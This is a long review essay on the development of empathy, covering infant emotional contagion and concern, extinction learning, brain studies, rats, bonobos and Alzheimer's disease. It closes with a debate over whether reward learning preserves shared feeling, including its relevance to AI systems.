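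Mirror-test results give Hoffman's theory little support. Of the 73 children that Paulus and colleagues tested at 18 months, 45 per cent recognised themselves. These children showed slightly more concern for their mothers than the others did, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.032), and they showed no more concern for the experimenter. If concern required explicit self-recognition, the two groups should have differed clearly in both cases.

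*Early empathy development* (Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues, 2025) followed 44 infants from villages in Uganda and 49 from in and around York, England, from 9 to 18 months. An adult pretended to hurt herself and either showed distress or stayed neutral, without responding to the infant in either case. The neutral condition helps to show whether infants react to the distress or just to the accident, and whether they pat the adult only because she is ignoring them. At nine months, infants in both places already showed concerned expressions, and a few had begun to comfort the adult. Comforting became more likely by 18 months. Ugandan infants were more likely than British ones to wait for an explicit sign that the adult needed comfort, but development was otherwise similar.

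Vreden and colleagues accept that a concerned face could reflect either contagion or some understanding of what the other person needs. They regard comforting as a clearer sign of such understanding, and the change in comforting during the second year is undisputed.

### Averages and individual children

These curves all show group averages. To find out whether early distress is the basis of later concern, researchers need to know whether the *same* children show both, and they can't learn that from averages. Suppose three children score 1, 2 and 3 for self-distress at one age and 0, 1 and 2 a year later. The average has fallen by one point, but the scores at the two ages are perfectly correlated because each child's score fell by the same amount. If the children instead scored 3, 1 and 2 the second time, the average would stay the same, but a different child would be the most distressed.

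Self-distress in *Caring babies* was closer to the second pattern. Its average hardly changed, but only one of the correlations between ages was significant. Different infants seem to have become upset at different visits, perhaps because they were tired or hungry. Stability is also hard to detect in a response that most infants never show. Concern was more stable. Infants who showed more of it at three months tended to show more at 18 months (*r* = 0.29), and the correlation between 12 and 18 months was 0.51.

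Whether concern is a general disposition also depends on whether infants who are concerned for one person are concerned for another. Davidov and colleagues report that they are, from as early as three months, while Paulus and colleagues found a significant correlation between concern for the mother and for the experimenter only at 18 months. The results are closer than they sound. In *Caring babies*, a single common factor explained between 42 and 54 per cent of the variation across the three tasks, depending on the age and on whether the measure was concern or inquiry. If three tasks all correlate with one another at *r*, the share that one factor explains is

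share = (1 + 2*r*) / 3

Even with no correlation, the share would be 33 per cent. Shares of 42 and 54 per cent correspond to correlations of about 0.13 and 0.31. Paulus and colleagues found correlations of 0.13 at six months and 0.29 at 18 months. Both teams seem to have measured a weak general tendency in infancy, and one team had more tasks and infants with which to detect it.

On average, empathy and helping continue to increase in the third year. In *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy* (2008), Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues observed 409 pairs of twins and found that both increased from 14 to 36 months. Differences between children also persisted, and genes contributed to them from 24 months.

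Some children are still prone to self-distress beyond the first three years. Bullinger, Christner and colleagues (2026), in *Individual differences in empathy‐related responses in early childhood*, watched 362 German and Canadian children aged three to six while an experimenter pretended to trap a finger in a clipboard. They found four typical patterns of response, which they called prosocial, empathic, self-distressed and uninvolved. The self-distressed children, whom an average could easily hide, were less outgoing and active than the others, but no worse at a computer task that required them to ignore distractions. This is weak evidence against the idea that distressed children lack self-control, because ignoring distractions is not much like calming down. The children were seen only once, so nobody knows whether the self-distressed ones had been easily upset as babies.

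### Reactive babies who learn to calm down

*From negative reactivity to empathic responding* (Abramson, Paz and Knafo-Noam, 2019) comes closest to testing whether concern builds on distress. The researchers studied 275 infants at nine months and 301 at 18 months, including 194 at both ages. Parents reported how readily their infants became afraid, sad or upset at being restricted, which together make up negative reactivity. They also reported on regulation, including how easily the infants could be soothed. The researchers observed the infants' fear of a stranger and their distress during interaction with their mothers, then recorded how the infants responded when an experimenter pretended to be in distress.

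At a single age, reactivity looked like an obstacle. Infants who were more fearful, or more upset by restrictions, showed more self-distress at the experimenter's distress. Over time, the relation was different. Infants who were sadder or more upset by restrictions early on later showed *more* concern and inquiry, but only if they had become easy to soothe by the later age. A simple model of this pattern is

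*C*₁₈ = *a* + *bR*₉ + *cS*₁₈ + *dR*₉*S*₁₈

where *C* is concern, *R* is reactivity, *S* is how easily the child can be soothed, and the subscripts give the age in months. One more point of reactivity changes the expected concern by *b* + *dS*₁₈. If *d* is positive, this can be close to zero for children who are hard to soothe and clearly positive for those who are easy to soothe.

This is consistent with the idea that concern requires both some distress and some ability to contain it, as Eisenberg's hypothesis also suggests. If early distress only interfered with concern, reactive infants should have become less concerned than others. If it were irrelevant, reactivity shouldn't have mattered even in children who could be soothed.

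However, negative reactivity is different from contagion. An infant who screams when someone straps her into a car seat is upset about her own situation, and may or may not cry when others cry. Fear is also an exception, because it was associated with self-distress at the time but not with later concern. And some infants may just have more expressive faces, which would make them look sadder at nine months and more concerned at 18 months, unless they were crying too hard for a coder to see any concern.

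Paulus and colleagues also found that children with more negative emotionality gained more concern for the experimenter between 14 and 18 months (*p* = 0.046), but not for their mothers. However, highly negative children with sensitive mothers gained less concern for both over this period. If soothing turns distress into concern, these children should have gained the most. But the researchers judged sensitivity from eight minutes of play, which may reveal little about what a mother does when her child is upset. *Which Aspects of Parenting Predict the Development of Empathic Concern During Infancy?* (Orlitsky, Davidov and colleagues, 2025) separates mothers' responses to distress from their responses at other times and from their general warmth, which would allow a fairer test.

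### What early concern predicts

At 12 months, 14 per cent of the infants in *Caring babies* tried to help or comfort the mother or the experimenter, and by 18 months 41 per cent did. Davidov and colleagues report that infants who showed more inquiry at three months were "more than three times more likely" to help at 18 months. That comes from an odds ratio of 3.41 for a full point on the inquiry scale, but the standard deviation at three months was only 0.29 points. An infant one standard deviation above the average had odds of helping about 1.4 times as high (3.41^0.29 = 1.43), which would raise the chance of helping from roughly 41 to 50 per cent. The increase was similar for concern at six months.

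It is still remarkable that watching a three-month-old for a few minutes can help predict what she will do more than a year later. The prediction isn't very robust, though. It was only just significant for inquiry at three months (*p* = 0.048), and in the main analysis empathy at 12 months didn't predict helping, although it was measured closer in time to the helping.

Self-distress measured at any age didn't predict helping. Eighteen-month-olds were more distressed when their mothers were hurt than when the experimenter was, and helped their mothers far more often (37 per cent against 10 per cent), but they were no more concerned for them. The children who became most distressed weren't the most likely to help, so the difference in averages doesn't show that the children helped to relieve their own distress. Toddlers may help their mothers more often because they are used to them and have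 had more practice.

The link between early concern and aggression is less straightforward. In *Predicting externalizing behavior in toddlerhood from early individual differences in empathy* (2020), Paz, Orlitsky and colleagues followed the same Jerusalem children to 36 months and combined concern and inquiry into one empathy score. Boys who had scored higher at 3, 6 and 18 months were less aggressive and defiant at 36 months, according to their preschool teachers. In girls, higher scores sometimes went with more such behaviour, especially in their mothers' reports at 18 months. Paz and colleagues suggest that some empathic girls approach others assertively or can't yet regulate their sensitivity. But mothers' and teachers' reports at 36 months hardly agreed (*r* = 0.14), so the results depend heavily on who filled in the questionnaire.

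Mothers reported that children with low empathy scores at 3, 6 or 18 months became more aggressive and defiant between 18 and 36 months, while those with high scores didn't. Paz and colleagues describe early empathy as protective. But the more empathic girls tended to have more of these problems at 18 months, so part of the pattern may be the less empathic girls catching up.

Hay, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, followed firstborn children in Wales for longer, from pregnancy to age seven. At seven, 12 per cent met the criteria for conduct disorder or oppositional defiant disorder. Early anger and a lack of empathy predicted these diagnoses. Here, too, the warning sign was a lack of concern, though the researchers didn't measure contagion separately.

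*Predicting autism from young Infants' empathic responding* (Paz, Roth-Hanania and colleagues, 2024) measured some of these responses separately in 59 infants, 38 of whom had an autistic older sibling and so a higher chance of being autistic themselves. Nine of the 59, all boys, were later diagnosed with autism. Between 6 and 12 months, these nine had shown less concern than the others when an adult in the room pretended to be hurt (0.52 against 0.95). They smiled along with laughing people as much as the other infants did, and self-distress at the experimenter's pretended injury at six months didn't predict the diagnosis.

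So it seems that concern can be low while a simple form of contagion is intact. This is compatible with the layered account and predicted by the independent one. But the contagion was of joy and the concern was for pain, so the infants may have had difficulty with negative emotions in particular. At six months, they also looked away from the injured experimenter more than the others did, which would have made it hard to show concern for her. When the researchers took both measures into account, neither predicted a diagnosis by itself. The study included only nine diagnosed children, too few to separate these explanations.

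### From newborn crying to later sympathy

Nobody appears to have followed contagious crying from birth to later sympathy. The newborn experiments tested babies only in their first days. *Caring babies* began at three months, Paulus and colleagues at six, Roth-Hanania and colleagues at eight, and Abramson and colleagues at nine. A 2026 review, *Developing kind emotions in caring environments*, covers development from newborns' crying to concern for others, but says only that early arousal "is thought to gradually give rise" to concern. Bulgarelli and Jones doubt even that, and mention that a baby who cries along may be competing for a caregiver's attention, which would give contagious crying almost the opposite purpose to sympathy.

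One reason for the gap may be that contagion is hard to measure in an individual baby. A researcher would have to subtract how much each baby cries at white noise from how much she cries at another baby, and differences of this kind are unreliable. If the two measures are equally variable, the reliability of the difference is

*r*_difference = (*r*_average − *r*_between) / (1 − *r*_between)

where *r*_average is the average reliability of the two measures and *r*_between is the correlation between them. Suppose each has a reliability of 0.7 and they correlate at 0.5, because fussy babies cry more at both. The difference then has a reliability of only 0.4. If the true correlation between newborn contagion and later sympathy were 0.3, and the measure of sympathy had a reliability of 0.7, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.16. They would need roughly 310 children to have an 80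 per cent chance of detecting it, nearly twice as many as Davidov and colleagues recruited.

They could reduce that number by testing each newborn several times. They should also record how easily each child calms down, since contagion might lead to concern only in those who calm easily. Testing contagion again at three, nine and 18 months would show whether it fades. Recording how often each child hears other children cry while she is content would show whether contagion fades faster in those who have this experience most, as Learned Matching predicts.

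## Whether contagion is suppressed or lost in later life

Suppose a long-term study found that children who often hear crying while they are content soon stop catching the distress. They might have lost the link between the sound and the feeling, or they might still have it but suppress the response. Nobody could tell which by watching them on an ordinary day. A change of setting, a demanding task or brain damage might reveal the difference, because it could bring back a suppressed response but not a lost one.

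### What extinction leaves behind

Most of what psychologists know about the fading of learned responses comes from experiments on extinction. An animal learns that a tone comes before a shock, then hears the tone many times without a shock, and gradually stops freezing. In a simplified form of the classic Rescorla-Wagner model, each tone changes the strength *V* of the association by

Δ*V* = *k*(λ − *V*)

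where *k* is the speed of learning, and λ is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't. The same rule can describe the nursery child who hears 18 cries in a week while she is content. If *V* starts at 0.8 and *k* is 0.1, those 18 cries reduce it to 0.12.

In this model, extinction is unlearning. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers now widely accept that this is wrong, because extinguished fear can return without any new pairing of tone and shock. It can return with time (spontaneous recovery), after a shock without the tone (reinstatement), or when the animal goes back to the place where it learned the fear (renewal). *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment in which different groups of rats waited up to 14 days after extinction. The longer they waited, the more fear they showed.

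The animal therefore seems to learn something new that competes with the old association. If *E* is the original association and *I* is the inhibition learned later, the response is roughly

*R* = *E* − *cI*

where *c* is the share of the inhibition that carries over to the present setting. For the nursery child, *E* stays at 0.8 and *I* grows to 0.68. In the nursery, where *c* is 1, the response is again 0.12. If only half of the inhibition carries over to a hospital waiting room, the response there is 0.46. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* reports that fear can return even in places the animal has never seen, so what it learns about safety seems to carry over less well than what it learns about danger.

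This complicates the idea that people unlearn contagion. Even if babies learn it in the way Heyes proposes, later hearing cries while they are content would probably leave much of the original link between cries and distress intact. If contagion then returned after brain damage, that wouldn't show that the person had been regulating it, because the cortex also helps to inhibit extinguished fear.

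Extinction may actually erase a learned response in special conditions. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, mice explored an unfamiliar arena for five minutes, two hours before a session that combined a reminder of the tone with extinction. Their fear didn't return in any of the three usual ways. *Behavioral and neural bases of extinction learning in Hermissenda* describes sea slugs whose learned response didn't recover over three days when extinction began 15 minutes after learning. Both situations are very different from that of a child who hears classmates cry over several years.

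An adult might also fail to catch distress because of inattention, or because of habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. These explanations make different predictions:

| Why the adult doesn't catch distress | During a demanding task | In an unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates the response | It returns | Little change |
| Extinction | It may return | It returns |
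| Has lost the link | Still absent | Still absent |
| Doesn't attend to the other person | Even weaker | It returns if the setting draws attention to the person |
| Habituation | Little change | It returns if the signal also seems new |

### Brain responses from childhood to adulthood

In a 2010 brain-imaging study, Jean Decety and Kalina Michalska scanned 57 people aged 7 to 40 as they responded to scenes of pain. Michalska (2015), in *Emotion Understanding in Developmental Disorders*, reports that older participants responded less strongly in the posterior insula, which processes basic signals from the body, and more strongly in the anterior insula, which connects those signals with emotion and context. Responses in the orbitofrontal cortex shifted similarly, from a part that guides bodily reactions to one that relates them to outside events. Michalska concludes that a gut reaction to pain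 becomes less likely with age, and that "a more detached appraisal" may replace it.

This could be a sign of growing regulation, but activity in the insula doesn't measure how much distress someone has caught. A seven-year-old has also seen fewer injuries than a 40-year-old, so the scenes may have been more startling to the child and held their attention better. Adults might respond more like children to a kind of injury they hadn't seen before. And because the study compared different people at different ages, it can't show that anyone's response changed.

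A larger study, *Maturation of Pain Empathy from Child to Adult* (Levy, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018), casts doubt on the idea that adults become more detached. It measured the magnetic fields produced by the brains of 209 children, adolescents and adults. Children's responses to others' pain relied on a single rhythm in a region that processes touch. Adults' responses involved further processes, including activity in regions that help control the body's internal state, which the researchers associate with sharing feelings. Adults therefore seem to respond to others' pain in a more complex way, rather than simply responding less.

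Behaviour doesn't suggest a steady decline either. In the experiment by Ruffman and colleagues, adults looked sadder in response to crying than toddlers did. The adults included 32 people with an average age of 20 and 29 with an average age of 75, and the two groups reacted similarly to the videos (*p* = 0.60 for a difference in pattern). If decades of hearing others cry gradually reduced contagion, the older group should have reacted less to the crying than the younger group. However, the groups were small, and a sad face may express sympathy rather than contagion.

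### Physicians and out-groups

Physicians see other people's pain far more often than most people do. Heyes describes a 2010 study in which Decety and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity while physicians and non-physicians viewed images of others in pain. Just 110 milliseconds after an image appeared, the physicians' brains responded less than the non-physicians'.

Decety and colleagues write in their title that physicians "down-regulate" the response, but 110 milliseconds is hardly long enough to notice a feeling and calm it. Heyes suggests that physicians may have learned new associations, as the adults trained by Englis and colleagues did. To a doctor, a needle going into an arm often means a patient is about to get better. Doctors may also have become habituated to such sights, or may see the injury as a technical problem and pay less attention to the person.

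People who are easily upset by injuries may also avoid medicine. Heyes cites evidence that empathy declines during medical training, so selection probably isn't the whole explanation. But empathy could decline without contagion declining. A better study would follow medical students from their first year and show them both medical procedures and everyday accidents, in a hospital and elsewhere. Habituation to needles shouldn't much affect how they respond to a finger caught in a car door. Extinction should weaken their responses more in the hospital than outside it, whereas if the response has been lost, it should be equally weak in both places.

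People also respond less to the pain of those they regard as outside their own group. In a study by Sheng and Han (2012), this difference appeared 200 milliseconds after participants saw the image. Heyes thinks this is also too soon for people to have evaluated and suppressed an automatic response. She suggests that participants notice early in the experiment who is outside their group, and then pay less attention to those people's pain.

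Attention probably explains the out-group result better than the physicians' result. The early response to others' pain occurs even in distracted people, so inattention is a less convincing explanation for the physicians' difference at 110 milliseconds than for the out-group difference at 200. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different tasks.

People may respond weakly to an out-group because they never developed a stronger response, rather than because they suppressed or lost one. Someone who grew up with few members of another group may never have learned to link that group's expressions with feelings, particularly if the expressions look a little different. Researchers have to test the young as well to find out whether the response was once stronger.

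### Rats and bonobos at different ages

Adult rats often free a trapped rat of their own strain, but seldom one of an unfamiliar strain. In *Neural activation associated with outgroup helping in adolescent rats*, Breton, Eisner and colleagues (2022) tested whether adolescents make the same distinction. Male rats of a white strain had two weeks to learn to free a rat from a tube, either a cage-mate or a rat of an unfamiliar black-and-white strain.

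| Rats that came to open the tube consistently | Cage-mate | Unfamiliar strain |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 4 of 13 | 6 of 8 |
| Adults | 6 of 8 | 0 of 16 |

The difference between adolescents and adults in helping the unfamiliar strain is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001 on an exact test). The adolescents also seem to have preferred strangers to cage-mates, but the groups were so small that this could be chance (*p* = 0.08). They play-fought with the cage-mates they freed and mostly sniffed the strangers, so they could tell the two apart. Adults' reluctance to help strangers therefore can't be due simply to a new ability to recognise them.

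Breton and colleagues also measured a protein that builds up in brain cells after they have been active. Adolescent rats had less activity than adults in the hippocampus, including in CA2, an area that helps distinguish familiar from unfamiliar individuals. The researchers suggest that CA2 suppresses help to outsiders in adults. The protein shows which cells were active but not what they did, so a proper test would silence CA2 in adult rats to see whether they start freeing strangers.

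Adult rats can regain this kind of helping. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, found that adults that had lived for two weeks with one rat of another strain went on to help strangers of that strain. Living together may have lifted a restraint, for example by making the other strain less frightening, or the rats may have learned during those two weeks to respond to the other strain's signs of distress. Testing rats after only a few minutes of harmless contact would better distinguish these explanations, because it would leave little time for such learning.

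Breton and colleagues acknowledge that the adolescents may have opened the tube out of curiosity about an unusual rat rather than in response to its distress. They also suggest that some adolescents may have caught so much distress from their cage-mates that they couldn't concentrate on the door. In that case, the group that helped less would have had more contagion. Measuring stress hormones could help to test this, but the researchers didn't do so. They also tested the adolescents after the adults rather than at the same time.

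In bonobos, too, juveniles may console others more than adults do. In *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others*, Clay and de Waal (2013) found this among 36 bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where juveniles were more likely than adults to console the victims of fights. Orphans coped less well with distress and consoled less than bonobos raised by their mothers, which fits the link between coping and consoling that Clay and de Waal reported in another paper that year.

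In *Factors shaping socio-emotional trajectories in sanctuary-living bonobos*, Kordon, Webb and colleagues (2024) combined observations from five periods at this sanctuary between 2011 and 2021. Their analysis of consolation covered 61 bonobos aged up to 14. They estimated that the odds of a mother-reared bonobo consoling a victim fell by about 45 per cent for each standard deviation increase in age. Orphans consoled less than young mother-reared bonobos, but their rate hardly changed with age.

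A general loss of interest in others doesn't explain well why bonobos console less as they grow up. Females spent more time in friendly contact as they aged and males spent less, yet the decline in consolation didn't differ significantly between the sexes. Better emotional regulation is also an unlikely cause, since the young bonobos that coped best with distress consoled most. Older bonobos may instead have reserved consolation for relatives, which Kordon and colleagues left out to compare orphans fairly with the others. The researchers also observed only some of the bonobos more than once, so part of the decline may reflect differences between individuals. They didn't measure how much distress the consolers caught, so consolation might have declined while contagion stayed the same.

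### Alzheimer's disease

If adults suppress contagion, damage to the parts of the brain that suppress it should bring it back. *Heightened emotional contagion in mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease* (2013), by Virginia Sturm and colleagues, looked for evidence of this in 237 people: 111 healthy controls, 62 with mild cognitive impairment (which often precedes dementia), and 64 with Alzheimer's disease.

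The researchers measured contagion with the Personal Distress scale of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a common empathy questionnaire. According to Alzforum's *Does Shrinking Temporal Lobe Make AD Patients Overly Sensitive?*, caregivers or spouses answered for the participants. People with mild cognitive impairment scored higher than controls (*p* < 0.01), and people with Alzheimer's scored higher still (*p* < 0.001).

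On brain scans, people with higher scores had less tissue in three areas of the right temporal lobe. There was weaker evidence of the same relation elsewhere in the temporal lobes, including the front of the hippocampus. Depressive symptoms were also more common in patients, but had no such link with brain volume. They should have had one if the relation arose only because the sample included both healthy people and patients, which tends to make any two things that worsen with the disease correlate.

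Sturm and colleagues suggest that these parts of the brain normally help to inhibit emotion, so losing them releases it. They also draw on earlier scans showing that Alzheimer's weakens a brain network involved in memory, while one involved in emotion becomes more strongly connected. In frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people aloof, these changes are reversed. But in an interview with Hughes (2013) in *With Alzheimer’s Comes Empathy*, Sturm called part of this explanation speculation.

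The questionnaire is the weakest part of the evidence. In one item that Hughes quotes, caregivers rated whether "being in a tense emotional state scares him/her", but that fear needn't involve anyone else's emotion. People who can no longer follow what is happening around them have good reason to be frightened in tense situations. The scale measures a tendency to personal distress, and contagion is only one possible cause. *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such measures, notes that some researchers question whether this scale measures empathy at all. Caregivers also usually know the diagnosis and may expect a patient to be easily upset.

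The study tested each person at only one stage, so it couldn't show that anyone's contagion had increased. A later paper, *Differences and Similarities in Empathy Deficit and Its Neural Basis*, partly fills this gap. It reports that what it calls emotional contagion increased over time in patients with two forms of Alzheimer's. In the form that mainly affects language, however, the increase was related to changes in the insula and in frontal and parietal areas, not in the temporal-lobe areas that Sturm and colleagues had found.

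Not all patients show higher distress. *Social cognition assessment in Chinese adults with mild cognitive impairment* reports that 25 patients averaged 1.98 on a Chinese version of the Personal Distress scale, compared with 7.71 for 25 controls. A second small study found similarly low scores, but its participants with more distress again had less brain tissue. So the link between distress and tissue loss may be more reliable than the claim that patients are more distressed than healthy people.

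If Alzheimer's increases contagion by weakening inhibition, patients should also have trouble holding back their emotions. *Self-awareness in Dementia* cites a study in which people with moderate Alzheimer's were as good as controls at hiding their feelings. In another study, which used disgusting films, people with frontotemporal dementia were worse at hiding their feelings than people with Alzheimer's or controls. Yet frontotemporal dementia tends to make people less responsive to others, so losing deliberate control is evidently not enough to increase contagion. Patients with Alzheimer's might still have lost a more automatic kind of inhibition that these tasks don't measure.

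*Heightened emotion processing as a compensatory mechanism in persons with Alzheimer's disease* proposes a rival explanation, that patients rely more on emotion as language and thinking fail. A patient who can't follow a conversation may watch faces more closely and so catch more emotion from them. If so, contagion should grow most in patients who have lost the most language, whereas the release explanation predicts the most growth in those who have lost the brain areas that inhibit emotion.

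More recent work by Sturm's research centre suggests that patients' concern for others is greater too. *Medial Temporal Lobe Tau Aggregation Relates to Divergent Cognitive and Emotional Empathy* compared 68 people with symptoms of Alzheimer's with 37 healthy controls, again using ratings by people who knew them. On scales from 7 to 35, the patients scored 5.3 points lower for perspective-taking and 3.6 points higher for empathic concern. Each figure compares patients and controls with equal scores on the other scale, which exaggerates the differences. Without that adjustment, the published estimates imply gaps of about 3.2 and 2.3 points.

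If these ratings are accurate, people can become more concerned for others while becoming worse at taking their perspective. De Waal's model allows for this, since it doesn't make concern depend on perspective-taking. But relatives may mistake a patient's greater warmth or dependence for concern.

*Elevated emotional contagion in a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease* (Choi and Jeong, 2017) measured contagion through behaviour and brain activity rather than a questionnaire. When 11-month-old mice with an Alzheimer's-like condition watched another mouse receive shocks, they froze more than healthy mice of the same age, and activity in parts of the insula and amygdala, two regions involved in emotion, became more synchronised. However, healthy adult mice also freeze when they see others in pain, so the condition may exaggerate a normal response rather than release one that adults suppress.

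A more direct test in people would be to play recordings of crying and of equally harsh noise to the same patients at several stages of the disease, and measure their facial and bodily reactions. If the disease releases contagion, their reaction to crying should grow more than their reaction to noise, without any new experience of sharing others' distress. Healthy adults could hear the same recordings while keeping a long number in mind. If they normally regulate contagion, the extra effort should make them react more to crying, but if they normally ignore crying, it should make them react less.

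## Whether shared feeling would survive reward learning

A stranger's crying still bothers many adults, though most have heard other people cry many times without being harmed. If people learn from experience which situations are bad for them, they should have learned long ago that hearing a stranger cry isn't one of them. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that shared feeling is a by-product of how brains learn about reward. Steven Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, replies that the same learning would soon remove it. Both are also interested in whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn in a similar way would come to care about people.

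Millidge uses "empathy" to mean feeling and responding to others' emotions as if they were one's own, which includes contagion, while Byrnes uses it to mean only the motivation to see others do well. Apart from this difference in definition, they disagree about whether someone who learns from reward would keep treating another person's suffering as bad.

### Reward, value and prediction error

A reward function is the fixed part of a learning agent that determines which events count as good or bad. An animal's reward function might count pain as bad, and food as good when the animal is hungry. A learned value is the agent's changeable estimate of how much reward a situation will bring. For example, a child learns a negative value for a stove after it burns her.

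The agent changes its estimates by means of prediction errors, the differences between what it expected and what it got:

δ = *r* + γ*V*′ − *V*

Here *V* is the value of the present situation, *r* is the reward that arrives (negative if it is a punishment), and *V*′ is the value of the situation that comes next. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent raises its estimate of *V* when δ is positive, meaning that things went better than expected, and lowers it when δ is negative. The Rescorla-Wagner model of extinction works the same way but leaves out *V*′.

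### How value could spill over from self to other

A brain can't experience every possible situation, so it has to guess the value of new ones from those it already knows. Millidge argues that it does so from an internal description of each situation, which it builds by finding patterns in sensory input. Efficient descriptions reuse the same parts. If the brain's descriptions of "I am in pain" and "you are in pain" had nothing in common, it would need two copies of every such concept, and at least twice as much storage and experience.

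The two descriptions should therefore overlap. If similar descriptions receive similar values, my brain will assign some of the badness of my own pain to yours, even if my reward function is completely selfish. Millidge calls this a misgeneralization, because the brain extends a value to a case where it doesn't apply. He thinks the same thing happens in a separate system that learns to predict bodily reactions such as flinching, and that this produces the visceral feeling of another's pain. That feeling is closer to contagion than the motivation to help is.

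The theory predicts that people feel more for those who resemble them, and Millidge cites evidence that people empathize less with a species the longer ago its ancestors diverged from ours. But the perception-action model and Learned Matching also predict stronger responses to similar individuals. Millidge acknowledges that the theory is very close to the perception-action model. The theory adds the claim that evolution didn't need to produce a special ability to share feelings.

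Brain scans offer a more direct test of whether the descriptions overlap. In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) found one pattern of activity that predicted how much pain people felt and another that predicted how much pain they thought others felt. Neither pattern predicted the other kind of rating. Earlier researchers had seen the same broad regions respond to both kinds of pain, but different cells within those regions might have been responsible.

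The overlap may also vary between people. As many as a quarter say they feel pain when they see someone else hurt. Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, recruited 40 such people and 25 others. Arrows on a screen showed whether the participant or the experimenter was about to get an electric shock, although the experimenter's shocks were fake. A computer program was less accurate at telling whose shock it was from the brain activity of people who feel others' pain than from that of the other participants.

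This supports Millidge's premise for some people but doesn't settle the dispute, because Byrnes accepts that the descriptions overlap. He needs only a difference that the brain can learn from. If a program can tell the two cases apart from a scan, the brain probably can too, since it has far more detailed information.

### Tofu and feta

Byrnes first objected in a comment on Millidge's essay. Someone who likes chocolate might at first expect a reward on seeing another person eat some. But no taste follows, which produces a prediction error, and after enough of these errors the person should expect the reward only when eating chocolate themselves.

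*Against empathy-by-default* illustrates the point with a child who loves tofu and may be pleased at her first sight of feta because the two look alike. After one bite, she knows what feta tastes like, and from then on she has separate feelings about each. Byrnes argues that "me eating tofu" and "Ahmed eating tofu" are just as easy to tell apart, since only the first fills my stomach. A baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get a hug, but Byrnes thinks this effect "doesn't even last five minutes, let alone a lifetime".

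He thinks the overlap in meaning does last. Some of the same brain cells represent tofu whoever is eating it, so a person can understand that Ahmed is enjoying his lunch without being motivated by it.

The comparison with food may make the correction look easier than it is. A bite of feta provides a strong, immediate signal, whereas the only evidence that another person's distress is harmless to me is that nothing happens. Animals can learn when an expected outcome doesn't occur, as in extinction, but much of the original association survives.

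### A worked example

A small calculation shows how a response could disappear while the association behind it survives. The calculation illustrates the argument and isn't a model of the brain.

Suppose an agent's own distress activates two features in its description of the situation, "distress" and "self", while another's distress activates "distress" and "other". The agent values a situation by adding up the weights of its active features. The weights start at −0.5 for "distress", −0.5 for "self" and 0 for "other". The agent therefore values its own distress at −1. It values another's at −0.5, and this is the spillover.

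Own distress really does bring a reward of −1, but another's brings 0, and nothing else follows in either case. When the agent meets another's distress, the prediction error is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. The agent then changes the weight of each active feature by a small fraction *k* of the error:

Δ*w* = *k*δ

With *k* at 0.1, the weight of "distress" rises to −0.45 and that of "other" to 0.05. The agent now estimates its own distress at −0.95, which slightly understates how bad it is, so the next time it is distressed, it lowers the weights of "distress" and "self" a little. One round consists of one experience of each kind.

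| | "Distress" | "Self" | "Other" | Value of own distress | Value of another's distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | −1 | −0.50 |
| After 10 rounds | −0.34 | −0.59 | 0.25 | −0.93 | −0.09 |
| In the long run | −1/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |
| In the long run, if another's distress brings −0.4 | −0.47 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −1 | −0.40 |

Byrnes is right that the response to another's distress eventually disappears. It shrinks by about four-fifths in ten rounds. Whether it takes five minutes or five years to disappear depends on how fast the agent learns and how often it encounters other people's distress.

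But "distress" keeps two-thirds of its weight, which "other" cancels out. If the agent heard a scream in the dark and couldn't tell at first whether anyone else was there, "other" might not become active, and the scream would have a value of −1/3. Extinguished fear can return in a new place in much the same way.

A baby who couldn't distinguish herself from others at all would have only the "distress" feature to learn from. If 80 per cent of the distress she registered was her own, the feature's value would settle at −0.8 whoever was crying. Byrnes's correction can't start until a baby can make some distinction between herself and others, although the implicit kind that Davidov and colleagues describe would be enough.

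The table's last row shows the alternative that Byrnes favours. If the reward function itself assigns another's distress a reward of −0.4, learning does not remove the agent's response. The response changes slightly, then stays at −0.4 for life.

### Two ways to keep the spillover

The agent's selfish reward function might still support concern if other people's welfare predicted its own. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that this is normal for a child, who depends on the people around her. Suppose her mother's distress leads to her own 40 per cent of the time, because meals come late or nobody plays with her. If her own distress has a reward of −1 and γ is 1, she would value her mother's distress at 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4, as if she had an innate reward for caring.

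This kind of learning certainly happens, as Church's experiment with rats showed. But a value learned this way should last only as long as the connection does. Byrnes points out that children who grow up knowing they mustn't drive don't go on avoiding cars as adults. If children cared about their parents only because of this kind of learning, we would expect them to stop caring just as readily once they could support themselves.

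The commenter answers that being nice to people pays off in almost every environment, so adults keep correctly predicting that it will. This might well explain considerate behaviour towards colleagues and neighbours. It is a less convincing explanation of concern for people who can never return the favour, such as earthquake victims on another continent. Concern might spread from the mother to strangers because they resemble her, but experience would correct this second spillover just as it corrected the first.

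Alternatively, the brain might block the correction. In an earlier essay, *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts* (2022), Byrnes suggests that innate parts of the brain may detect when a feeling belongs to someone else and withhold the error signal. In the example, the agent would learn only from its own distress, and another's distress would keep its value of −0.5. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose do something similar with artificial agents, which learn to predict reward only from their own experience. However, the designers add concern for others separately.

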